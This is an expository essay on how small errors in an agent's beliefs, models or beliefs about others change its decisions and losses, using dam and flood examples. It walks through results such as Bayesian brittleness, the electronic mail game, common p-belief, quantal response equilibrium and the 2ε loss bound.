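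Stanca's investment example meets these conditions. An investor with logarithmic utility divides their wealth between a safe asset that pays 1/3 and a risky one whose payoff is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best share to put in the risky asset is about 71.6%. If the investor wrongly shifts 1% of their probability to a risky payoff of exactly 1, the share they choose rises by about one percentage point, to about 72.6%.

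The floodgate, with its tie, is robust but not strongly robust. If utility is unbounded, the choice can be stable even when the value is not. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2019) describes an agent that must guess a number, with a loss equal to the squared error. The agent is nearly sure that the number is close to 0, but it gives a total probability of 1/*n* to two numbers near √*n* and −√*n*. By symmetry, its best guess is always 0. Its expected loss is 1 for every *n*, although it would be 0 if the agent were certain of 0.

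### Which errors count as small

The errors so far have moved a small share of probability to extreme, distant states, but an error can also move a lot of probability a very short way. Such an error is large in total variation distance but counts as small under weak convergence, which requires only that the average of every bounded continuous function converge.

Suppose the river floods the farms if its level rises above 5 metres. An operator assigns 20% probability to a level of exactly 5.000 metres and the rest to lower levels, so they see no chance of a flood and leave the gate closed. If the 20% should have been on 5.001 metres, the chance of a flood is 20% and the gate should be open. The error is 0.2 in total variation but only a millimetre in the level. Kadane and Chuang, who use weak convergence, show that a two-way decision like this is unstable only if the belief puts enough probability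 exactly on the threshold to change the decision.

Sensors can create thresholds even when the utilities have none. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, recast here in terms of a reservoir, the level is either 0.5 or 1, with equal probability. The agent guesses the level, aiming to minimize the expected squared error. Its only instrument is a float switch that is on when the level is at least 0.5. The switch is always on, so the best guess is 0.75, which gives an expected squared error of 1/16. But suppose the agent believes that the lower level is 0.49. It then expects the switch to reveal the level perfectly, so it guesses 1 when the switch is on. If the lower level is really 0.5, its expected squared error is 1/8, twice what it would have been with the right belief. The result is the same if the agent's belief is off by a millionth instead of a hundredth.

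Utilities are bounded here and every set of states and actions is compact, so the problem comes from the switch, whose output changes abruptly with the level. Kara and Yüksel prove that continuity returns if costs are bounded and continuous, the set of actions is compact, and the distribution of readings varies continuously in total variation as the state changes. Unlike the switch, a gauge that adds bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise to the level satisfies this last condition, because levels of 0.49 and 0.50 produce nearly the same distribution of readings.

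If the agent's belief is close to the truth in total variation, bounded costs are enough, and no such condition on the sensor is necessary. But data often guarantee only weak convergence. Suppose an operator records river levels exactly and uses the record as their belief, giving each past level equal probability. If the true distribution is continuous, it gives the recorded levels a total probability of zero, so the total variation distance is 1 however long the record is. The belief still converges weakly to the true distribution as the record grows. The operator can do better by smoothing the record, provided the true distribution has a density. With finitely many states, the two kinds of convergence are the same, so the problem doesn't arise.

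The Wasserstein distance offers a different measure. It is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where movement is the share of probability times the distance it travels. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, study sequential decisions with bounded costs. If *L* is the largest rate at which the best value changes with the state, β is the discount factor, and the costs are known, then the error in the best value is at most

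β/(1 − β) × *L* × (largest Wasserstein error in the predicted next state)

If β = 0.9, *L* = 10 per metre and predictions are off by a centimetre, the value is off by at most 9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.9. A finite *L* is easier to guarantee when nearby states have similar costs and lead to similar next states.

In Wasserstein distance, moving 1% of the belief from around 0 to 10,000 is an error of about 100, and the mean can't move by more than this distance. So the large jump in Stanca's example is a response to an error that is also large by this measure. But the misplaced millimetre is a Wasserstein error of only 0.0002 metres and still reverses the operator's decision. No single distance suits every problem. Wasserstein distance works well when utility changes gradually with the state, and total variation works well when utility has sharp thresholds but a limited range.

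### Errors that a maximizer seeks out

In control problems, an agent predicts what each of its actions will do. A model that is nearly right about any particular action can still mislead an agent that searches all its actions for the one with the best predicted outcome.

Kara and Yüksel give an example in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* with actions *u* from 0 to 1. Any action below 1 actually leads to a state that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent's model predicts the same spread, but starting at *uⁿ* instead of 0. For any fixed action below 1, this error shrinks to zero as *n* grows. But for the action *u* = *e*^(−1/*n*), the predicted range starts at 1/*e*, about 0.37, for every *n*. Costs are lowest between 0.37 and 1.37, so the agent chooses this action. It expects a cost of 1.1 per step but incurs about 1.42. Increasing *n* from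 10 to 100 changes the action from about 0.905 to 0.990 but leaves both costs the same.

(No other action would have had a better result, so the agent's choice lost nothing, though the result was worse than it expected.) To exclude such cases, we must require the model's error to be small for all actions at once.

In a second example, the error does cause a loss. The process moves to state 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. In the agent's model, it can stay just short of 1, at 1 − 1/*n*, by taking an action that loses nothing, so the predicted state is off by only 1/*n*. Since the agent never expects to be at exactly 1, its plan can prescribe any action there without seeming worse, including one that loses 3. In reality the agent reaches state 1 immediately and loses 3 at every step from then on, when it could have lost nothing.

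Kara and Yüksel give two remedies. The first requires the plan to be optimal from every starting state, including those the agent never expects to reach. The second restricts the agent to an equicontinuous family of policies, meaning that one limit on how abruptly actions may change between nearby states applies to every policy in the family. The agent then can't have a sensible action at 1 − 1/*n* and a very different one at 1. Both also rely on regularity conditions, such as bounded continuous costs and predictions that vary continuously with the state and the action.

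### What learning does to an error

Evidence often shrinks a small error in a belief, but it can also magnify it. Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a dam is cracked at 0.0001 and another puts it at 0.001. An instrument then gives a reading that is 1,000 times as likely if the dam is cracked. By Bayes' theorem, the first engineer's probability rises to about 0.09 and the second's to about 0.50, so the gap between them grows from 0.0009 to about 0.41. If a repair is worthwhile above 0.10, only the second engineer will order it.

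Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, show that the problem can be much worse if the agent is also slightly wrong about how the data arise. They call inference brittle if arbitrarily small changes to the model can produce almost any conclusion from the same data. They construct such changes by cutting a tiny gap around the agent's observed data.

Suppose a river gauge has 2,000 possible readings, one for each millimetre, all equally likely whether or not a flood is coming. The readings carry no information about floods, so an operator who starts with a flood probability of 0.01 should keep it when the gauge reads 2.417 metres. A second operator has the same model, except that when no flood is coming, the gauge never reads 2.417 and the other readings are very slightly more likely to make up for it. The two models differ by only about 0.0005 in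 total variation. But under the second model, a reading of 2.417 can only mean a flood, so the second operator's probability goes from 0.01 to 1. If the gauge read to a thousandth of a millimetre, the difference between the models could be a thousand times smaller and have the same effect.

This depends on every individual reading being very unlikely. Owhadi and colleagues' theorem assumes that, as the resolution becomes finer, the probability of any given reading goes to zero under every setting of the model's parameters. When the number of possible outcomes is fixed and finite, inference is robust to small enough errors. Their example is a bag with one coin that always lands heads and 101 fair ones. After ten heads in a row, the chance that a randomly drawn coin is the unfair one is about 0.91, and it hardly changes if the bag really holds 100 coins or the fair ones are slightly unbalanced.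 Rounding the gauge's readings to the nearest 10 centimetres would also help. Each reading would have a probability of 0.05, so cutting a gap would take an error about a hundred times as large. But the operator would learn less from a gauge that worked, and Owhadi and colleagues suggest that learning and robustness conflict in general.

Björn Sprungk's *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2020) gives a more favourable result. For fixed data, small changes in the prior belief or in the logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the data in each state) change the conclusion at most in proportion. The factor can be large and grows as the data become more informative, as with the engineers. Brittleness is consistent with this result because the two use different measures of error. Cutting the gap changes the likelihood of the observed reading only from 0.0005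 to 0, but this is a large change by Sprungk's measure because the logarithm goes from about −7.6 to minus infinity.

The gap also has to be in the right place. If the second operator had chosen it before looking at the gauge, the reading would have fallen into it only about once in 2,000 tries. A de-conditioning lemma from Simchowitz and colleagues makes this precise for errors in the prior. Suppose two agents agree on how likely the data are in each state, and their prior beliefs are δ apart in total variation. Then their beliefs after seeing the data are at most 2δ apart on average, where the average is over the data that one of them expects. The reasoning takes three steps:

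1. The agents agree on the likelihoods, so their joint beliefs about the state and the data are also δ apart, and their predictions of the data are at most δ apart.
2. Replace the second agent's predictions of the data with the first's, but keep the conclusions that the second agent would draw from each possible result. This moves the second agent's joint belief by at most δ.
3. The altered joint belief is now at most 2δ from the first agent's. Since both predict the data equally, this distance is exactly the average distance between their conclusions.

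On average, the two engineers' beliefs end up at most 0.0018 apart. They can end up 0.41 apart, but only after a reading that both engineers thought very unlikely. The lemma holds for any amount of data, so Simchowitz and colleagues can use it to bound how much a wrong prior can hurt an agent that learns as it acts.

It gives no protection against someone who picks the data, or who adjusts the model after seeing them. It also assumes that the agents agree on the likelihoods. If they don't, the same argument works with their joint beliefs about the state and all the data, but the distance between these beliefs may grow with every observation. Suppose the operators want to know whether the river is flood-prone, which doesn't change between readings, and the second operator wrongly thinks that the gauge never reads 2.417 on a river that isn't flood-prone. This mistake will probably have no effect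 after one reading, but after 5,000 there is a 92% chance that 2.417 has come up at least once, which would make the second operator certain that the river is flood-prone.

### Errors that more data does not remove

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth exactly. An agent that learns with such a model usually settles on the setting that fits the data best, but that setting may still be inaccurate about what matters for the decision.

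Owhadi and colleagues consider an agent that assumes its data follow a bell curve. With enough data, it learns the correct mean and standard deviation, whatever the true distribution is. It then puts the chance of a result at least six standard deviations from the mean at about 2 in a billion. But for other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance can be as high as 1/36, about 14 million times higher. The agent would then wrongly skip a precaution that costs 1% of the loss it prevents. They concede that this case is almost perversely extreme, since moderate amounts of data would show that the distribution is nothing like a bell curve. They worry more about distributions that look like a bell curve in the middle but have fatter tails, which may be hard to detect.

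A much smaller error may mislead an agent that learns from other people's behaviour. The economists Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii show this in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (2020). In their model, each person starts with some private information and then learns only by watching what others do, which depends on their tastes as well as their beliefs. Everyone eventually learns the truth if they are all right about the distribution of tastes, but if they are even slightly wrong, they may all become certain of the same conclusion regardless of what the truth is.

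In a simplified version, farmers want to know how severe the next flood season will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If they were all sure that the severity was *s*, a share *s* of them would build defences. But each farmer slightly underestimates how many others would build, and expects a share of only *s* − 0.01. Suppose that the severity is 0.5 and that the farmers initially believe this. Half of them build defences. Each farmer sees this, expected 49%, and concludes that the severity must be 0.51. Now 51% build defences, so the farmers revise their estimate to 0.52. After 50 rounds, they are all sure that the season will be the worst possible. They would have reached the same conclusion if the true severity had been 0.2, because nothing they observe after the start depends on the river. They would also have reached it with an error of 0.001, but more slowly.

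Some direct evidence would prevent this. Suppose that in each round the farmers give a weight of 10% to a reliable measurement of the river and 90% to what they infer from each other. Their estimate then settles where the mistake raises it as much as the measurement lowers it, at 0.01 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.09 above the truth. A mistake of 0.001 would leave them only 0.009 too high. Having fewer possibilities to distinguish also helps. If the severity can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, a farmer who sees 50% of the others building defences will still conclude that it is 0.5, because the 49% they would expect at that severity is closer to 50% than what they would expect at any other. Frick and colleagues likewise find that learning is less fragile when people face a simpler question.

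A single agent can run into the same difficulty. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to agents that must pay for information. An agent that is nearly sure of the truth has little reason to buy more, so each new observation may bring it very little evidence. If it misreads its observations in a consistent direction, the misreading, however slight, may eventually outweigh the evidence, and learning can then fail completely. A small enough error would not have this effect if each observation brought at least some fixed amount of evidence.

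## Errors in beliefs about what other agents believe

An agent's world model often has to include other agents, whose actions depend on their own beliefs, including their beliefs about the agent. For example, farmers who start with the right estimate of the river but slightly wrong beliefs about each other can end up certain of a terrible flood season.

Game theorists sort beliefs into levels. A first-order belief is about the state of the world, such as whether a storm is coming. A second-order belief is about the state and other people's first-order beliefs, a third-order belief adds their second-order beliefs, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In some games, an error at the hundredth level can matter as much as one at the first.

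### The electronic mail game

The standard example is the electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through it with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who get the payoffs below. Suppose they operate two dams on the same river, and each must open or close a gate without seeing what the other does.

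| Weather | Both closed | Both open | Only one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (probability 0.51) | 2 each | 0 each | −4 for the one who opens, 0 for the other |
| Storm (probability 0.49) | 0 each | 2 each | −4 for the one who opens, 0 for the other |

Only Lizzi receives the forecast. If it predicts a storm, her computer sends a message to Joanna's. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, so the two keep exchanging confirmations until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each operator's screen shows how many messages their own computer has sent.

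1. Lizzi's screen shows 0. The weather will be dry, so she keeps her gate closed.
2. Joanna's screen shows 0. Either the weather will be dry (0.51), or a storm is coming and Lizzi's message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). Joanna is therefore 99% sure that it will be dry and that Lizzi's gate is closed, so she keeps hers closed.
3. Lizzi's screen shows 1. She knows that a storm is coming, but she has had no confirmation. Either her message got lost (0.01) or Joanna's answer did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly likelier, at 0.5025, and in that case Joanna is at step 2 with her gate closed. Opening is then worth at most 0.5025 × (−4) + 0.4975 × 2 = −1.015, and staying closed is worth 0. Lizzi stays closed.
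4. Joanna's screen shows 1. Either her answer got lost or Lizzi's reply to it did. Again the first is slightly likelier, and it would put Lizzi at step 3 with her gate closed, so Joanna stays closed too.

The same reasoning applies to 2 messages, 3 messages and every higher number. A storm sets off about 100 messages on average, after which both operators know about it, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels. They still leave both gates closed and get 0. If the storm were common knowledge, they could both open their gates and get 2, and neither would gain by deviating.

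More reliable messages don't help. The exchange lasts longer but still stops at some point, and each operator must then judge which of the last two messages was lost. The earlier one is always slightly more likely to have been lost, even if the chance of losing a message is one in a million.

### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that this kind of sensitivity is general. Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, which are the actions left after repeated elimination. The first round removes every action that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. Each later round removes every action that is a best response only to beliefs in which others take actions already removed. When the storm is common knowledge, both opening and staying closed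 are rationalizable.

If an action is rationalizable for an agent whose beliefs come from a model with finitely many possibilities, then changing those beliefs can make it the only rationalizable action. For any number *k*, however large, the changed beliefs can almost exactly match the original ones in the first *k* levels. The action then remains the only rationalizable one after any further change that is small enough.

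The theorem requires that for every action there is some possible state in which that action is strictly best whatever the others do (a richness condition). It also depends on what counts as a small error. Two sets of beliefs are close if they nearly agree, in the sense of weak convergence, at every level up to some high one, however much they differ beyond it (closeness in the product topology). Weinstein and Yildiz defend this choice by arguing that an outside observer can learn only finitely many levels of anyone's beliefs, and that people probably don't work out many levels of their own.

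They illustrate the theorem with two versions of the electronic mail game, written here in terms of the dams. In both, opening together in a storm is worth 0.4 to each operator, opening alone is worth −0.6, and staying closed is worth 0. Half of all messages get lost, so an operator whose last message went unanswered believes with probability 2/3 that it was lost. In the first version, the alternative to a storm is weather in which opening always loses, and the gates stay closed, as before. In the second, the alternative is a severe flood, in which an operator should open whatever the other does. An operator whose first message got no answer now believes with probability 2/3 that the other will open. Opening is then worth at least (2/3) × 0.4 − (1/3) × 0.6 ≈ 0.07, so the operator opens, and by induction so does everyone at every later step. After 50 messages, the operators in the two versions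 have the same beliefs about the storm through dozens of levels, but they stay closed in the first version and open in the second.

The general proof extends this. Suppose that opening is Lizzi's strict best response to some belief about the weather and Joanna's gate. Weinstein and Yildiz replace each Joanna she considers possible with one who is certain that her own action is dominant. Lizzi's belief about the weather does not change, but only one belief about Joanna's action now makes sense, and opening is the best response to it. They then repeat the construction one level higher each time.

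Beliefs with several rationalizable actions are therefore a bit like ties, because they lie on the boundary between regions where different actions are uniquely rational. A single agent that isn't at a tie has some margin for error, but Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2010) point out in *Uniform topologies on types* that a margin may not help in games. For example, under common knowledge of a storm, Lizzi loses 2 by staying closed if Joanna opens, yet an error at a high enough level can still rule out opening.

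Penta (2013) considers the theorem's richness condition too demanding in many settings, since it drops every assumption about payoffs that the agents might share. If both operators know that no flood can ever be severe enough to make opening alone worthwhile, the argument in the second version above fails at its first step. Another question is whether the errors should be small from the outset. In both versions, the operators initially assign only a 50% chance to the ordinary storm that they later know about. As Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge, Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris required the initial probabilities to be close too, and under that requirement only the version in which the gates stay closed has a counterpart. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that many real situations have no initial stage, only the beliefs people already hold.

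### Common *p*-belief

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a stricter kind of closeness in 1989. An event is common *p*-belief if everyone assigns it probability at least *p*, everyone assigns probability at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on indefinitely. With *p* = 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, shows that in an exchange like the electronic mail game, the storm never becomes common *p*-belief for any *p* of 1/2 or more. If only one message was sent, Joanna doesn't believe there is a storm. If two were sent, Lizzi doubts that Joanna believes it. Each further level of belief about the other's beliefs rules out an exchange one message longer, until no length is left. Even a long exchange is therefore not close to common knowledge in this sense.

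A single message without confirmations does much better. Suppose Lizzi's computer sends one message, with a 1% chance of loss, and Joanna's sends nothing back. If the message arrives, Joanna is certain of the storm, and Lizzi is 99% sure that Joanna knows. Lizzi also knows that Joanna can work this out if she got the message. The storm is then common 0.99-belief. With the payoffs in the table, Lizzi can open and expect 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94, provided Joanna opens when she gets the message. As the chance of loss goes to zero, this approaches 2, the expected payoff that common knowledge would allow.

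Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives a short proof of the general result. In the dam game, opening in a storm is a best response for an operator who assigns probability at least 2/3 to the other opening, since 2 × 2/3 − 4 × 1/3 = 0. If both operators plan to open whenever they assign probability at least 2/3 to the storm being common 2/3-belief, each then assigns probability at least 2/3 to the other opening, so the plan is a best response to itself. More generally, if each player strictly prefers to follow an equilibrium when the payoffs are common knowledge, then a nearby equilibrium exists when the payoffs are very likely to be common *p*-belief with *p* near 1. The players may not choose that equilibrium, because staying closed may be another.

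Morris also notes that better information can reduce common *p*-belief. Suppose the chance of a storm is 0.99 and neither operator gets a forecast. They can both open their gates and expect 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Now suppose Lizzi gets the forecast and the computers are reconnected, with their endless confirmations. If Joanna's screen shows 0, dry weather (0.01) is slightly more likely than a lost message (0.0099), so she keeps her gate closed. The same induction then applies, and the operators keep their gates closed in every storm. They get 2 only in dry weather, for an average of 0.02.

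### Closeness defined by behaviour

In *Topologies on types*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006) compare beliefs by the behaviour they allow. For a given action in a given game, they find the smallest ε for which an agent with certain beliefs could rationally take the action when agents may settle for anything within ε of the best response. Beliefs converge in the strategic topology if this ε converges for every action in every game.

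In one version of the electronic mail game, each player gets 1 if both invest in the good state, −2 for investing alone, and 0 for not investing. If the good state is common knowledge, investing can be fully rational. After any finite number of messages, investing can be justified only if players accept choices whose expected payoff is more than 1/2 below the best available. The players' beliefs therefore never get close to common knowledge in the strategic topology, even though they agree with it at more and more levels as the number of messages grows.

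Behaviour is continuous in this topology by construction, so the result is somewhat circular. A more useful result would identify which beliefs are close without checking every game, and Chen and colleagues largely provide one. If two sets of beliefs are close at every level, with the same bound on the error at each, they are also close strategically. The converse also holds when the limiting beliefs come from a finite model. When the limit is common knowledge of a single fact, convergence amounts to common *p*-belief in that fact with *p* approaching 1.

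Weinstein and Yildiz would object that nobody can check infinitely many levels of belief one by one, but a single event sometimes establishes all of them. If a siren sounds at both dams, and each operator who hears it can be nearly sure that the other does too, the storm is common *p*-belief for a high *p*, and neither operator has to consider each level separately.

### Matching pennies

In the dam game the operators want to do the same thing, but small errors matter in a different way when agents' interests conflict, as in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the sides are the same, the opponent wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0.

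If the matcher believes that the opponent will show heads with probability *q*, then heads is worth *q* and tails is worth 1 − *q*. The matcher's best response jumps from tails to heads as *q* passes 1/2, just as the floodgate's did at 0.10. The opponent's best response jumps from heads to tails when the probability it assigns to the matcher showing heads passes 1/2.

In matching pennies, no pair of definite choices can be an equilibrium, because whoever is losing would switch. The only equilibrium is for each player to show heads with probability 1/2. Each player is then indifferent between heads and tails, so any mixture is a best response, but only the even mixture leaves the other player indifferent too. A lone decision-maker is usually indifferent between options only by coincidence, whereas the equilibrium here requires both players to be indifferent.

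In matching pennies, a maximizer who wins when the coins match and believes that its opponent will show heads with probability 0.51 will show heads every time and expect to win 51% of rounds. An opponent who predicts this will show tails every time, and the maximizer will win nothing. Choosing heads or tails with equal probability would have won half the rounds on average against any opponent.

### Quantal response equilibrium

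McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replace the jump between best responses with a gradual change. Each player chooses better options more often than worse ones and expects the others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this way to the others' actual choice probabilities. The usual version uses softmax, in which the odds of choosing one option over another are exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the difference in their expected utilities and T is a temperature.

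Suppose the matcher now wins 9 for two heads and still 1 for two tails. At a temperature of 1, the matcher shows heads with probability 0.894 and the opponent with probability 0.313. Against this opponent, heads is worth 9 × 0.313 = 2.82 to the matcher and tails is worth 0.69. The difference of 2.13 gives odds for heads of *e*^2.13, or about 8.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.894. Against this matcher, the opponent wins with probability 0.106 by showing heads and 0.894 by showing tails. The difference of −0.788 gives odds for heads of about 0.455 to 1, which is a probability of 0.313.

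| Temperature | Matcher shows heads | Opponent shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.313 |
| 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.117 |
| 0.02 | 0.522 | 0.100 |
| Exact best responses | 0.500 | 0.100 |

In the last row, the matcher's larger prize for heads has no effect on how often the matcher shows heads, because the matcher's mixture has to keep the opponent indifferent and the opponent's payoffs haven't changed. But Jack Ochs found in laboratory experiments published in 1995 that people's own payoffs do affect their choices in such games. McKelvey and Palfrey applied their model to one of these games and also fitted it to other sets of experimental data. The notebook *Doing statistical game theory* retraces their analysis of the game. The model predicts the direction of the effect correctly but tends to overstate its size, and Jacob Goeree and colleagues later added risk aversion to correct for this.

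However, a good fit can be weak evidence. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that the general model can match any pattern of behaviour in any game of this kind, even under fairly strong restrictions on the players' errors. The softmax version with one temperature for everyone is much easier to refute, because in the example above it allows only pairs of probabilities on a single curve.

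Even when each agent responds smoothly, a small change can make the outcome jump. In the two-dam example, with the storm common knowledge, a temperature of 0.5 and the loss from opening alone raised to 8.5, there is an equilibrium in which each operator opens about 95% of the time and another in which they almost never open. At a loss of 8.6, only the second remains. Each operator's response to the other is continuous, but a slight drop in one's willingness to open makes the other less willing, and at 8.6 these declines continue until both have almost stopped opening.

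### Learning when a disagreement is hidden

Feedback between agents can also ruin learning. Murooka and Yamamoto (2023), in *Higher-Order Misspecification and Equilibrium Stability*, study two producers who damage a shared environment. If they produce amounts *x*₁ and *x*₂, the quality of the environment is

*y* = *a* − θ(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + noise

The harm θ is 0.8, but the producers know only that it lies between 0.7 and 0.9. They observe *y* in every period but not each other's production. Each receives *y* + *x* − *x*²/2, where *x* is their own production, so the best amount to produce is 1 minus their estimate of θ. The second producer is slightly too optimistic about the baseline *a*.

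If both producers know about this difference of opinion, the resulting error is small. The first producer learns the true θ. The second finds the environment worse than expected and attributes this to production, so their estimate of θ settles slightly too high, at about 0.8025 if they overestimate *a* by 0.001.

But suppose that each producer wrongly assumes that the other shares their view of *a*. Murooka and Yamamoto prove that with any small enough amount of optimism, one producer almost surely ends up certain that θ is 0.7 and the other that it is 0.9.

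For example, if their estimates have drifted to 0.81 and 0.79, the first producer makes 0.19, assumes the other does the same, and expects total production of 0.38. (The optimism is small enough to ignore for the moment.) The total is really 0.19 + 0.21 = 0.40, which does damage of 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32. The first producer divides this damage by the total it expected and infers a θ of 0.32/0.38 ≈ 0.84. The second producer expects a total of 0.42 and infers 0.32/0.42 ≈ 0.76. Both inferences are further from the true value of 0.8 than the original estimates, so the gap grows.

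Without any optimism, no gap would open between the producers, because they start with the same beliefs and see the same data. A slight difference over *a* is enough to separate them, and their mistake about each other then widens the gap.

More evidence helped the farmers who learned from each other's defences, but it doesn't help the producers here, who already get new evidence about θ every period and misread it. Their choices don't jump either, since each producer's output changes by exactly as much as their estimate of θ. Murooka and Yamamoto find that learning tends to be fragile in this way when a state and people's belief about it have opposite effects on what they observe. Greater harm makes the environment worse, but believing the harm is greater makes people produce less, which improves it. Murooka and Yamamoto note that the same can happen in teams, and between firms that compete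 by choosing how much to produce.

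## What a wrong choice near a tie costs

Murooka and Yamamoto's producers did great damage without any jump in their choices. A maximizer can also do the reverse, switching to a completely different action while losing almost nothing. Suppose the floodgate operator puts the chance of a flood at 0.09 when it is really 0.11. The operator leaves the gate closed, which is worth −11, when opening it would have been worth −10. This policy is at the maximum distance from the right one, but the loss is only 1. If the operator's estimate is 0.0999 and the true chance is 0.1001, the policy is just as far from the right one and the loss is 0.01.

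### The 2ε bound

This holds for any set of options. Suppose an agent misjudges the value of each option by at most ε, and takes option *a* when option *b* is best.

1. The true value of *a* is at least its estimated value minus ε.
2. The estimated value of *a* is at least the estimated value of *b*, or the agent would have taken *b*.
3. The estimated value of *b* is at least its true value minus ε.

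So *a* is at most 2ε worse than *b*. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves the result this way, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses the same argument for policies chosen in a faulty simulator.

The agent loses the full 2ε only if it overrates *a* by ε and underrates *b* by ε. The operator's error of 0.02 makes the estimated value of leaving the gate closed wrong by 2 but doesn't affect the estimate for opening it, so the loss can't exceed 2. The loss is 1 because the truth is only 0.01 past the tie.

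The same fact has been a nuisance to psychologists. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) examined whether paying people for right answers makes them answer carefully. Suppose someone must say which of two objects is brighter, and earns a cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. They should name the first object whenever they put the probability that it is brighter above 1/2. But if their probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they can put the cutoff anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 and lose at most about 8% of their earnings.

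Such losses are small because a slightly misplaced cutoff causes few mistakes, and each one does little harm. Suppose the chance of a flood is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the operator opens the gate at 0.05 instead of the correct 0.10. The operator then acts wrongly on 5% of days, at an average cost of 2.5. This adds 0.125 a day to the 9.5 that floods and precautions cost with the right cutoff. A cutoff of 0.075, half as far off, would reduce the extra cost to a quarter, about 0.03 a day. But an operator who learns from results gets very little feedback about a cutoff that is slightly wrong.

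### Many choices in a row

An agent that acts repeatedly may lose something at every step. Tětek and colleagues assume that each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of γ the agent can get at most 1/(1 − γ). As with Xu's changes in reward, an error of at most ε per step in the agent's utility function shifts the value of any policy by at most ε/(1 − γ). By the 2ε bound, the agent therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound is tight. Suppose one action yields 1 every time and another yields 1 − 2ε, but the agent thinks that both yield 1 − ε. Since they look equally good, it may take the worse one forever and lose exactly 2ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 2 out of a possible 100.

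Errors in transition probabilities can be much more expensive, because a single wrong prediction may affect everything that follows. Suppose each prediction of the next state is within δ of the truth in total variation distance. We can then match up the predicted course of events with the real one so that, if they have agreed so far, they agree at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. They still agree after *t* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^*t*. At worst, the agent gets full utility in one and nothing in the other from the moment they diverge. If the first step's utility comes before any prediction can go wrong, the agent misjudges the value of a policy by at most

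1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

and loses at most twice this by choosing the best policy in its model. Tětek and colleagues give this bound on the loss, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that no better bound on the misjudgement is possible. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, it allows a misjudgement of about 50 out of 100, where the older bound, with its factor of 1/(1 − γ)², allowed 99. Lobel and Parr explain that the older proof lets a new share δ of the probability go wrong at every step, and these shares eventually add up to more than the whole.

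Tětek and colleagues also show that the actual loss can come within a factor of 2 of their bound. For example, suppose a dam yields a utility of 1 at every step until it collapses, and nothing afterwards. A good maintenance routine prevents collapse entirely, while a bad one leaves a 2% chance of collapse at each step. The agent thinks the chance is 1% with either, so it is indifferent and may always use the bad one. For γ = 0.99, the agent thinks both routines are worth about 50, but the good one is worth 100 and the bad one about 34.

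An error of one percentage point therefore loses the agent two thirds of the value it could have had. The 2ε bound still holds, but ε is the error in the values, which here is about 50, so options that tie in the agent's model can differ greatly in actual value.

The bound also assumes that the agent estimates the value of whole policies to within ε. Many learning systems instead estimate the value of each state and, at every step, take the action that seems to lead to the best states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents a 1994 result by Singh and Yee for this case. If the estimates are off by at most ε, each choice loses at most 2γε, but the agent can lose this much at every step, for a total of up to 2γε/(1 − γ). The survey calls this bound "pessimistic but finite". With γ = 0.99 and values between 0 and 100, an error of 1 gives a bound of 198, although the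 agent can lose at most 100.

Still, Tětek and colleagues give a reason to prefer a maximizer with slightly wrong beliefs to an agent that has the right beliefs but settles for plans up to ε short of the best. They consider agents that can rewrite their own policies. A loss at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1) of its size today, so an agent that tolerates a shortfall of ε today may adopt a policy that will lose ε/γ^(*t*−1) from step *t* on. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this reaches 10 by about step 45, which is all the utility there is to lose. A maximizer with slightly wrong beliefs doesn't decline like this, since it never makes a change that looks worse to it. (These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every agent that settles for less will end up this way.)

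### When utility leaves something out

The losses considered so far are in the agent's own utility. If that utility omits something important, a switch that barely lowers it may still do others great harm. In 1985, the economists Akerlof and Yellen built a model of the business cycle on a similar gap between private losses and wider effects. Firms that fail to adjust their prices and wages after a shock lose an amount that is second-order in the size of the shock (roughly proportional to its square), while the effect on the economy is first-order (roughly proportional to the shock itself).

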